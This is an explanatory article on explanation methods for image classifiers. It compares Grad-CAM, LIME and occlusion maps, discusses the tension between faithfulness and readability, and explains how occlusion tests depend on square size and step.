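# Faithfulness versus interpretability in explanation methods, and occlusion tests of saliency maps

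## What do faithful, interpretable and locally accurate mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a numerical score for each category it can recognise. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of multiplications, additions and cut-offs. The numerical settings used in the calculation, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every step of its calculation for a given photograph, but the printout would contain billions of operations, and most readers still wouldn't understand why the score for "cat" was high. Explanation methods are meant to explain the score in a form that a person can understand. For images, the usual form is a saliency map, a picture that assigns each region of the input a number for its importance to the score.

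Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ran a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat through VGG-16, a mid-2010s classifier whose 1,000 categories include "boxer" and "tiger cat". A bright patch over the cat in a saliency map for "tiger cat" is a claim only that the pixels under the patch influenced the tiger-cat score more than the other pixels did. It is not a claim that the photograph contains a cat or that "tiger cat" was the network's top answer. A map for "airliner" on the same photograph would be good if it correctly marked whatever moved the airliner score.

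*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the task as ranking the pixels of one image by their influence on the score of one class. This score is normally the raw number before softmax, the last step of the network, which turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability for "tiger cat" can rise merely because the score for "boxer" fell, so a map based on the probability would mix a pixel's effects on the two scores.

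### The four properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Selvaraju and colleagues define a visualisation's faithfulness as its "ability to accurately explain the function learned by the model". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to pick out every image region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Faithfulness does not depend on the quality of the classifier, so a faithful map of a bad classifier shows its bad reasons.

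Interpretability is how easily a person can read and use an explanation. Researchers also apply the word to models, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that the field has no settled technical definition. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, come closest to the sense that matters for saliency maps with "complexity", the mental effort needed to understand an explanation. In practice, formulas for complexity mostly measure some kind of size. Their survey also found that papers use terms inconsistently. What one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity, which is otherwise a common synonym for faithfulness.

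Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a person expects the right evidence to be, whether or not the model uses that evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from faithfulness for language models, and the distinction also applies to images. Their paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two common ways to measure plausibility: comparing the model's highlights with highlights that people made, or asking people directly. Neither method examines what the model computed. Plausibility also differs from interpretability, because a reader can understand a map at a glance and still think it highlights the wrong evidence.

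Local accuracy is faithfulness restricted to one input and to inputs close to it. A network's behaviour on all possible photographs is too varied for one heatmap to describe. Pointed ears might drive the tiger-cat score in one photograph, while the striped coat drives it in another that crops out the ears. A saliency map is therefore a local explanation, and people should judge it as one. The definition doesn't specify how close an input must be. A photograph with every pixel a shade darker is clearly close to the original, but it is much less clear whether the same photograph with a grey square over the cat's head is close too. A map can be accurate for the first kind of change and poor for the second.

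### A heatmap on a lesion

Medical scans show how an explanation can have one of these properties without another. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The paper reports that a classifier can identify the tumour type in a public collection of brain scans with high accuracy, even with no information about the tumour itself. It suggests this is because radiologists chose which two-dimensional slices to include, and their choices carry information about the diagnosis.

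A classifier trained on such data might come with a saliency map that shows a red spot on the tumour. The map would be easy to read, and a radiologist would find it plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the score depended on the position of the slice. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a model's prediction of reoffending, because the judge acts on it.

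Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used a brain tumour benchmark with a documented bias of this kind, containing 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Their ordinary classifier identified the tumour type correctly 93.63% of the time, but the brightest point of its saliency map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in only 27.24% of all images and 7.13% of those showing pituitary tumours. Perhaps the classifier relies on something other than the tumour and the maps correctly point elsewhere, or perhaps it relies on the tumour and the maps are wrong. The hit rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Akter and colleagues do not claim that it can.

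They then retrained the classifier with an added objective that rewards maps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. Hits rose to 36.02%, but of three measures of faithfulness that remove or restore parts of the image, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study covers a single dataset, network and random seed, so the exact sizes of these changes matter little. Still, it is a clear example of maps moving closer to what a doctor expects without a matching gain in how accurately they describe the model.

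A more direct approach is to alter the lesion in the image. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, painted over the cancers in mammograms with texture from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell. He then subtracted the average fall from painting over regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference measures how much the classifier relies on the lesion in particular, and computing it doesn't require a saliency map. The classifier relied on the lesion less in dense breasts than in others, by 0.34 on the scale of the score, or by 0.24 after adjusting for differences between the cases. A heatmap centred on the lesion would tend to overstate the lesion's role more often in patients with dense breasts.

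Newer models have the problem too. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested the heatmaps of medical vision-language models, which take both images and text, in three ways: overlap with annotated boxes, agreement with radiologists' outlines, and the effect of hiding image patches. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. The chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed all three.

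An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, and this combination can be the most useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. Its saliency maps marked faces and hairstyles, which people wouldn't consider good evidence of a profession. The maps pointed to a real fault in the training set, where 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. Balancing the training set raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 82% to 90%.

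### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Most saliency methods start from gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose very slightly. Backpropagation, a single backward pass through the network, computes the gradients for all of its numbers.

The simplest map uses the gradient at each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by analogy with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight gives that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear formula approximates the score for class $c$, $S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. The map shows the absolute values of $w$. It is locally accurate in the strictest sense, for vanishingly small changes, but it may not be very informative about what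 happens when a whole ear disappears. Such maps also tend to look noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes its gradients further up the network. In convolutional networks such as VGG-16, each convolutional layer scans the image for many learned patterns and produces one grid, called a feature map, per pattern. Each cell records how strongly the pattern is present at that position. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and late ones to something more like object parts. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it detects the most meaningful patterns and still records where they are. In VGG-16, the layers after it discard position.

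The method begins with the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. Averaging these gradients over all $Z$ positions of a map gives one weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{(i,j)}}$$

Here $(i,j)$ stands for the row and column of a cell.

A large positive weight means that more of pattern $k$ would raise the score for class $c$. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation that goes by the name of ReLU:

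$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In a toy example, two feature maps cover a grid of four cells. The first map responds to pointed ears and has a 4 in the top left cell, and the second responds to a boxer's muzzle and has a 3 in the bottom right. Their weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −0.2, so the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which leaves only the ears highlighted.

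Setting the map's negative cells to zero, as the final ReLU does, makes the map much better at locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the bright part of each map for photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, and counted how often the predicted class or the box was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the final ReLU and 74.98% without it. Negative cells mostly belong to other objects in the picture, such as the dog when the class is "tiger cat".

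For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches smoothly over the photograph. With an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. The stretching produces the soft blobs in published Grad-CAM images, and the maps lose fine structure. Selvaraju and colleagues show a case where the maps miss the thin frames of bicycles, probably for this reason.

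Neither formula guarantees faithfulness. The average gives a pattern the same weight everywhere, even if the network responds to it in one corner but not in another. HiResCAM, a later variant in Poolpol and colleagues' comparison, skips the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient to avoid this.

### The methods compared with it

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which computes a sum of the last feature maps, weighted by the network's output weights. CAM therefore works only on networks that average each feature map and feed the averages directly into the output. On these networks, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor. Other networks must have their architecture changed and be retrained before CAM can be used.

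*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation. Like an ordinary gradient calculation, this method sends a signal from the score back to the pixels, but it discards negative signals at every cut-off on the way. The resulting image has crisp outlines but is no longer a true gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this image, pixel by pixel, by the stretched Grad-CAM map.

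The last method is c-MWP, short for contrastive marginal winning probability, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). It produces a map by passing a fixed amount of probability down from a class such as "elephant" through the network's positive connections. It does the same for an artificial "non-elephant" class, then subtracts the second map from the first and keeps only the positive values.

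### Class-specific and class-agnostic maps

A class-specific map depends on which class score it explains. In the photograph of the two animals, Grad-CAM marks the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". A class-agnostic map shows what is influential in the picture generally. Attention maps are the usual example in transformers, a newer network design that splits an image into patches. They show how much weight one part of the network gives to each patch, and calculating them doesn't involve a class. Guided Backpropagation is in between because its formula starts from one class score, but its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical.

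Comparing a class-specific map with a class-agnostic one can distort the result. Poolpol and colleagues ranked the patches of breast MRI scans by each map, hid them in that order, and tracked the classifier's confidence in its answer. A lower area under the confidence curve is better. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.336, last-layer attention 0.407 and a random order 0.512. When they made Grad-CAM class-agnostic too, by averaging it over all the classes, it scored 0.475, worse than attention. A good part of its lead had therefore come from using class information. The classifier was right on only 57% of its 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models, but a fair comparison would still need to account for whether each map is class-specific.

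### Why a map needs something to be compared with

A classifier's answers are easy to check because each test photograph has a label, but saliency maps have no equivalent. People can outline the cat in a photograph, and a radiologist can outline a tumour, but a map's agreement with these outlines measures only its plausibility. Nobody can outline what the network used, because even with the full calculation available, there is no agreed way to reduce it to one number per region. A region's importance depends on the alternative it is compared with, such as slightly darker pixels or missing ones.

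Researchers can sometimes show that a map is wrong without knowing the right one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they describe what the network had learned. Even this check is open to dispute, because guided and plain backpropagation performed equally well on the custom tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). Passing the check also shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way.

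To go further, a researcher has to pick a stand-in for the missing answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the same problem in text, notes that these stand-ins rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so results depend on the choice. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a locally accurate reference, so they chose the occlusion map, which is made by hiding one patch of the photograph at a time and recording how much the score changes.

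## Must a more faithful explanation be harder to read?

Selvaraju and colleagues turned to the occlusion map because they wanted Grad-CAM to be both faithful and interpretable, and saw a tension between the two. They wrote that "a more faithful visualization is typically less interpretable", and the reverse. As an extreme case, they argued that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody can read for a deep network.

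A perfectly faithful explanation of a large network can't be easy to read. That doesn't mean an ordinary heatmap must get harder to read each time it gets more accurate, because ordinary heatmaps are very far from complete descriptions of the network.

Grad-CAM gives a small example of the trade-off between faithfulness and readability when it discards negative cells, such as those on the boxer's muzzle in a map for "tiger cat". This makes the map cleaner but removes the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues recover that evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients, which gives a second map of the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. The two maps together describe the network better than either does alone, but the reader has twice as much to look at.

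### A different claim about models

The claim that more faithful explanations are harder to read is different from an older claim about models, that accurate ones are harder to interpret than simple ones. Selvaraju and colleagues also make the older claim, contrasting hand-written rule systems, which are easy to follow but not very accurate, with deep networks, which are accurate but hard to follow. The older claim matters to someone choosing which model to build. The claim about explanations takes the model as given and concerns how much of it a readable account can capture. For example, a tiny decision tree may be a perfect explanation of itself even if it predicts badly.

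Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, disputes the older claim. In Li's system, one language-model agent writes explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the prompts to make the two consistent. Li reports that the system predicts better than strong competing models on tasks including customer churn and patient survival. However, Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the real patterns in the data, not to a model. The results therefore suggest that explanation is compatible with accurate prediction, but they don't show how well a short explanation can describe an existing network.

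### How LIME sets one aim against the other

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wrote the tension into a formula. Their method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's output for any input it supplies, and no access to the calculation inside. They too thought that complete faithfulness usually requires the complete model, so they asked only for local accuracy. LIME chooses the explanation

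$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $f$ is the network's score for one class (LIME uses the probability), and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. $\mathcal{L}$ is the local error, which measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ on altered versions of the photograph, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of regions that $g$ uses. The "arg min" is the candidate with the smallest sum of error and penalty, so an extra region is included only if it lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty.

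For an image, LIME first cuts the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of variants by keeping a random selection of patches and turning the rest grey, and runs the network on each one. It then records each variant as a row of ones and zeros, $z'$, with a 1 for every patch that is still visible. The explanation $g$ is a weighted sum of those entries, and its local error is

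$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance between the variant $z$ and the original, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant with one grey patch gets more weight than one with mostly grey patches, and a smaller $\sigma$ increases the difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for explanations of up to $K$ patches and to infinity for longer ones. Checking every possible set of $K$ patches would take too long, so LIME picks the patches with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. They set $K$ to 10 for the photograph they published. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time, took around ten minutes.

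The limit $K$ controls the trade between brevity and fit. Raising it can never worsen the best possible fit, because every explanation with at most five patches is still available when the limit is ten. However, a given method may not find the best explanation within the limit.

### What each extra term buys

An invented example shows how much faithfulness a short explanation loses. Suppose a network computes its "tiger cat" score by adding 4 points if the ears are visible, 2 for the stripes, 1 for the tail and 0.5 for the whiskers. The full photograph scores 7.5. The example uses equally weighted variants of the photograph, in which each part is visible half the time, independently of the others. An explanation may name only some of the parts, and it adds a constant for the average contribution of the rest.

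The variance of the score is its average squared distance from its mean. A part worth $w$ points contributes $w^2/4$ to it, so the four parts contribute 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, or 5.3125 in total. An explanation that names only the ears leaves 1.3125 unexplained, or 24.7% of the total.

| Parts named | Variance left unexplained | Predicted score for the full photograph (true score 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
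| Ears | 24.7% | 5.75 |
| Ears, stripes | 5.9% | 6.75 |
| Ears, stripes, tail | 1.2% | 7.25 |
| All four | 0% | 7.5 |

Each added part makes the explanation longer and more faithful, as the trade-off predicts, but the gains in faithfulness shrink quickly. Two parts cover 94% of the variance, and most readers could do without the whiskers. If all four parts mattered equally, naming one would leave 75% of the variance unexplained, and naming two would leave half. How much a short explanation loses therefore depends on how unevenly the model relies on different parts. An explanation of this kind can't be both short and accurate if the network draws a little evidence from hundreds of places.

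### Does a simpler explanation have to be wrong?

Only the explanation with all four terms was exact. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, aims to show that this is true in general. Rao measures how complex a model or explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that gives its output for every input. The central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model by this measure must differ from it on at least one input.

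Suppose a simpler explanation gave the same output as the model on every input. Its program would also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's. This contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler than the model.

The proof is sound and makes the extreme case precise, but it nearly restates the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length below which no exact copy exists. Rao treats this length as the mental effort needed to understand a function, which is doubtful, because a very short program can be harder to understand than a long list of plain rules.

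The theorem does not determine how large the error is. Rao offers a minimum, which is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is one flipped answer, perhaps on a single input out of billions. For a score that can take any value, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the minimum does not rule out a tiny error, such as an explanation that gives 0.7999 where the model gives 0.8.

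Rao also states that the average error over the inputs that actually occur must be above zero, but this isn't true in general. A classifier might have an elaborate rule for pictures of television static and a simple rule for everything else. If static never occurs among its inputs, an explanation that leaves out the elaborate rule is far simpler than the classifier and has an average error of zero.

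Another result concerns functions whose answer to each combination of $n$ yes-or-no inputs is decided by a coin flip. A full table of such a function has $2^n$ answers. The calculation in Rao's proof supports the conclusion that, with very high probability, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right. A copy of the table with $2n$ answers missing is short enough to qualify once $n$ is large, and it is wrong on at most $2n$ inputs. Trained networks are also very different from these random functions, because the list of a network's weights is tiny compared with a table of its answers for every possible photograph.

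Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error. The argument depends on the same minimum error. For a model with a continuous score, the argument rules out zero error but not an error too small to matter.

### Where the error falls

The theorem also does not establish where the error occurs. Suppose a network scores indoor photographs by the ears and outdoor photographs by the stripes. "It depends on the ears" is then a complete explanation for an indoor photograph and everything close to it. This explanation is simpler than the network, and it is wrong only for outdoor photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues relied on this possibility when they required only local accuracy. Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given length never has a larger worst-case error than the best global explanation of that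 length.

Errors far from the explained input can matter later if the inputs change. Li's theorem on shifting data implies, for example, that if an explanation has an average error of 0.5 in some region and a tenth of the inputs move into that region, the overall average error becomes at least about 0.05, however small it was before.

Shrinking the neighbourhood should make it easier for an explanation to be both short and faithful, because most curves look straight up close. But Rao's proof that local explanations can be short works only when the neighbourhood is so small that the score barely changes inside it. The explanation can then be a single number, such as "the score is about 0.8 around here", which is accurate but explains nothing.

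LIME can produce this kind of explanation. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used it to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on measurements of wines. Raising the width from LIME's default for tables of data, $\sigma = 0.75$, to 100 changed the ranking of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every weight in the explanation zero.

This happens because LIME makes its variants first and weights them afterwards. At $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly all the weight fell on the wine being explained. With photographs, even the closest variant has a whole patch hidden. If hiding one patch counts as a distance of 1, that variant has a weight of about 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.75$ and about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ at $\sigma = 0.1$. The unaltered photograph always has a weight of 1, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ it is effectively the only example, and a constant fits one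 example perfectly. An empty explanation is then almost ideal under LIME's formula, because its local error is close to zero and it mentions no patches.

Gaudel and colleagues propose a fix called S-LIME, in which $\sigma$ controls how much the variants differ from the original. For images, S-LIME partly fades patches to black instead of hiding them completely, and it weights every variant equally. If the score changes smoothly, the explanation approaches the gradient of the score with respect to each patch's fading as $\sigma$ shrinks. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and users still have to choose a wider neighbourhood. S-LIME also can't handle text, since there is no obvious way to partly fade a word.

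### Testing the trade-off with short linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured the effect of length directly. They trained small neural networks on 16 public datasets, including credit applications and house prices, and explained ten predictions from each. Most of their tests limited explanations to five terms, because the psychological studies they cite found that people could hold about seven items in short-term memory but work with only four or five interacting ones.

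Koriche and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an imaginary loan applicant. An explanation might have to fix six facts about the applicant to guarantee that the model approves the loan. An explanation that fixes only income and the ratio of debt to income would be much easier to understand, but the model might refuse 2% of the people who match it. They call this failure relevance error, which measures how much the model's output differs from the explained prediction among nearby cases that the explanation treats as equivalent.

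Relevance error fell steadily for their two methods as the limit rose from one term to eight, on all four datasets where they varied it. This is good evidence for the trade-off, at least within one family of explanations. With five terms, a tighter neighbourhood also reduced relevance error on three of the four datasets. The exception was COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset on which the network itself predicted poorly.

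LIME did worse at the same length of five terms. In all 160 cases, its explanation failed to reproduce the prediction it was explaining. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 on the best dataset to 0.783 on the worst. The cat example shows how this can happen, where the ears-only explanation predicts 5.75 for a photograph that scores 7.5 because it uses average values for parts that are all visible.

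Koriche and colleagues avoid the gap by requiring the explanation to match the prediction exactly, but this can make it fit the neighbourhood less well. In the cat example, the best ears-only explanation that gives 7.5 for the full photograph leaves 54% of the variance unexplained, instead of 24.7%. In their experiments, LIME often had the lower average error across the neighbourhood, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. So explanations of equal length can be faithful in different ways, and a method may give up accuracy at the input to gain it nearby. Koriche and colleagues designed their methods with relevance error in mind, which partly explains why LIME did worse on that measure, but LIME's failure to match the prediction is harder to excuse.

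### Room to improve on both counts

Making a method more faithful has to make its explanations harder to read only if they are already as faithful as possible for their length. Many methods fall well short of that. Koriche and colleagues also tested MAPLE, another local explainer, whose explanations usually had more than five terms and sometimes had hundreds. On a census dataset called Adult, MAPLE's average error was 0.269, against 0.152 for their own five-term explanations, so the shorter explanations were also more faithful. Grad-CAM may be another example, since it scored higher than Guided Backpropagation on both faithfulness and readability in Selvaraju and colleagues' tests.

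Using different terms can make an explanation both more faithful and easier to read. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". LIME can't explain this model by marking patches of the picture as visible or hidden, however many patches it uses, because the brown tint is everywhere. A sentence that mentions the tint would be simpler and more accurate than any map of patches.

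In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) tested how much detail a written explanation needs. The explanations described short mathematical formulas that a program had fitted to data. One copy of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, wrote each description, and another copy tried to rebuild the formula from it. If the two formulas disagreed noticeably on any of 200 inputs, the first copy wrote a more detailed description. There were up to five levels of detail, from the overall trend alone to a term-by-term account of the formula.

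The process produced a faithful description in 84.0% of 250 runs, and 57.2% of all runs needed no more than the second level of detail. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28). On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. The required length therefore depended heavily on how well the language model wrote and read the description in each attempt.

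The experiment is encouraging, but a long way from explaining an image classifier. The formulas had between 3 and 17 components, so even a complete description was short. A language model read the texts, and no person judged them. The second level required only each term and its direction, which wouldn't normally be enough to recover the coefficients so closely. The texts that passed probably contained more numbers than required, so the levels are a rough guide to length.

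### Models that contain their own explanation

Some networks avoid the approximation altogether for part of their calculation. Class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises, works on networks in which the class score is simply the average of the map:

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} L^c_{\text{CAM}}(i,j)$$

Here $S^c$ is the score for class $c$ before softmax, and $Z$ is the number of cells. If a map has four cells with the values 6, 2, 0 and 0, the score is 2, and the first cell contributes three quarters of it. The map is easy to read and is exactly what the network computed at that step.

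Getting an exact explanation can mean accepting a less accurate model. Selvaraju and colleagues report that a version of VGG-16 rebuilt to produce exact maps got its top answer wrong on 33.40% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.38% for the original. Grad-CAM leaves the original network unchanged and so keeps its accuracy, but its map only approximates what the later layers do.

Even the exact map explains only the last step, not the many earlier layers that produce each cell's value. Subhash and colleagues describe other designs with the same limitation. A concept bottleneck model first converts the input into named concepts, such as "striped coat", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A self-explaining neural network computes a weighted sum, but another neural network sets new weights for each input. A person can follow the final sum or list of concepts exactly,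 but the network that produced it is as hard to read as any other. Only a model small enough to follow from input to output, such as a short decision tree, is a complete explanation of itself.

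## How does an occlusion test work?

Like LIME, an occlusion test needs only the network's outputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, notes that the test therefore works even on commercial image-recognition services whose networks outsiders can't inspect.

To make an occlusion map, the tester follows these steps:

1. Run the network on the untouched image and record the score for the chosen class.
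2. Cover a square region in the top left corner with a fill, such as plain grey.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the new score.
4. Subtract the new score from the original score, and store the difference at the position of the square.
5. Restore the image, move the square along by a fixed step, and repeat from step 2 until the square has crossed the whole image.
6. Stretch the grid of differences to the size of the image.

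Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write the procedure as

$$\bar{x}^{\,i} = x \odot (1 - m_i) + z \odot m_i, \qquad a_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is an image made entirely of the fill, and $m_i$ is a mask that is 1 inside the square centred on position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ shows the fill inside the square and the photograph outside it. The function $f$ gives the score, and $a_i$ is the drop in score that goes into the map.

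Suppose we divide the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat into six patches, and the network gives "tiger cat" a score of 10 when none are hidden.

| Hidden patch | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A (cat's face) | 4 | 6 |
| B (striped flank) | 7 | 3 |
| C (cat's tail) | 9 | 1 |
| D (cat's paws) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| E (wall) | 10 | 0 |
| F (dog's face) | 10.5 | −0.5 |

The occlusion map is the last column laid out over the photograph. The network depends most on the cat's face and not at all on the wall, and the dog's face counts slightly against "tiger cat". The six drops add up to 10 here, but they don't have to, because each run hides one patch and leaves the other five in view.

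### Object or background?

The test comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings, such as the water around a boat. They slid a grey square over test photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph, they made one map of the probability of the correct class at every position of the square and another of the network's top answer.

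Their first photograph showed a pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. The network classified the image as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". The ball had been visible before, but it determined the label only when the stronger evidence, the dog's face, was hidden.

The second photograph showed a car with text on it. Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the feature map in the network's last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. This feature map responded to the text, but covering the wheel affected the probability of the correct class most. In a third photograph, of people and a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the probability depended on the dog. The classifier combines many feature maps, so a picture of the strongest activity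 can be a poor guide to what the network relies on.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their model was locating objects and not just using the broad scene. This conclusion has lasted less well than their procedure. Three photographs are weak evidence for a claim about a network with 1,000 categories, and the result does not necessarily hold for other classifiers, as the brain scans with informative slice positions show.

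### How large should the square be?

Bansal and colleagues showed that the squares can be too small or too large for the object, using a tennis ball on a blank background 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because enough of the ball always remained visible for the network to recognise it and the score hardly changed. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares marked a larger area, until the marked area was bigger than the ball.

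The ball looks larger on the map than it is because the square covering it is wider than the ball. A square 53 pixels wide completely hides a 19-pixel ball from 35 positions along each axis, so the map shows a full drop over an area at least 35 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the ball.

Real photographs contain objects of many sizes, and the tester doesn't know in advance which parts the network uses. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph whose maps focus on the main subject only when the squares are large. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the same dilemma for tissue images, where a large mask may remove several features at once, while a small one can amplify noise and give unstable results.

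Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on the "tiger cat" class and preferred 35 pixels as "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance". Both considerations concern how the map looks. They therefore chose the occlusion map's most important setting partly for readability, although they needed the map to check faithfulness separately from readability. They don't state the size they used in the comparison with Grad-CAM, but it was presumably also 35 pixels.

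Each drop correctly measures the network's response to a square of that size. But a 10-pixel map and a 90-pixel map measure reliance on different things, perhaps the edge of an ear and the entire head, and they can rank the same regions differently. Methods that produce smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM, may also match a smooth reference more easily than methods that produce fine outlines.

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure how much the size of the square affects the map. They compared maps made with a 29-pixel square with maps made at 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. The maps changed more than those of two other explanation methods did when those methods' settings varied. Changing the square from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, but the error in locating the object still varied by about 10% of its average, so a difference too small to see in the map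 can affect a measurement based on it.

### The step and the cost

The step is the distance the square moves between runs. For an image $d$ pixels wide, a square $p$ pixels wide and a step of $s$ pixels, the square has $\lfloor (d-p)/s + 1 \rfloor$ positions across the image, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a 29-pixel square and a step of 3, as in some of Bansal and colleagues' tests, a 224-pixel image has 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 in total. Selvaraju and colleagues added a border of zeros around the image so that the square could be centred on edge pixels and the map would be the same size as the photograph.

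When the step is smaller than the square, neighbouring squares overlap, and the tester has to decide how to combine their results. Bansal and colleagues assigned each drop to the centre of its square and stretched the grid smoothly. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses 5×5-pixel squares with a step of 1 pixel and gives each pixel the average drop over all the squares that contain it (25 for a pixel away from the edges). Overlap makes a map smoother, but it doesn't remove the blur caused by a large square.

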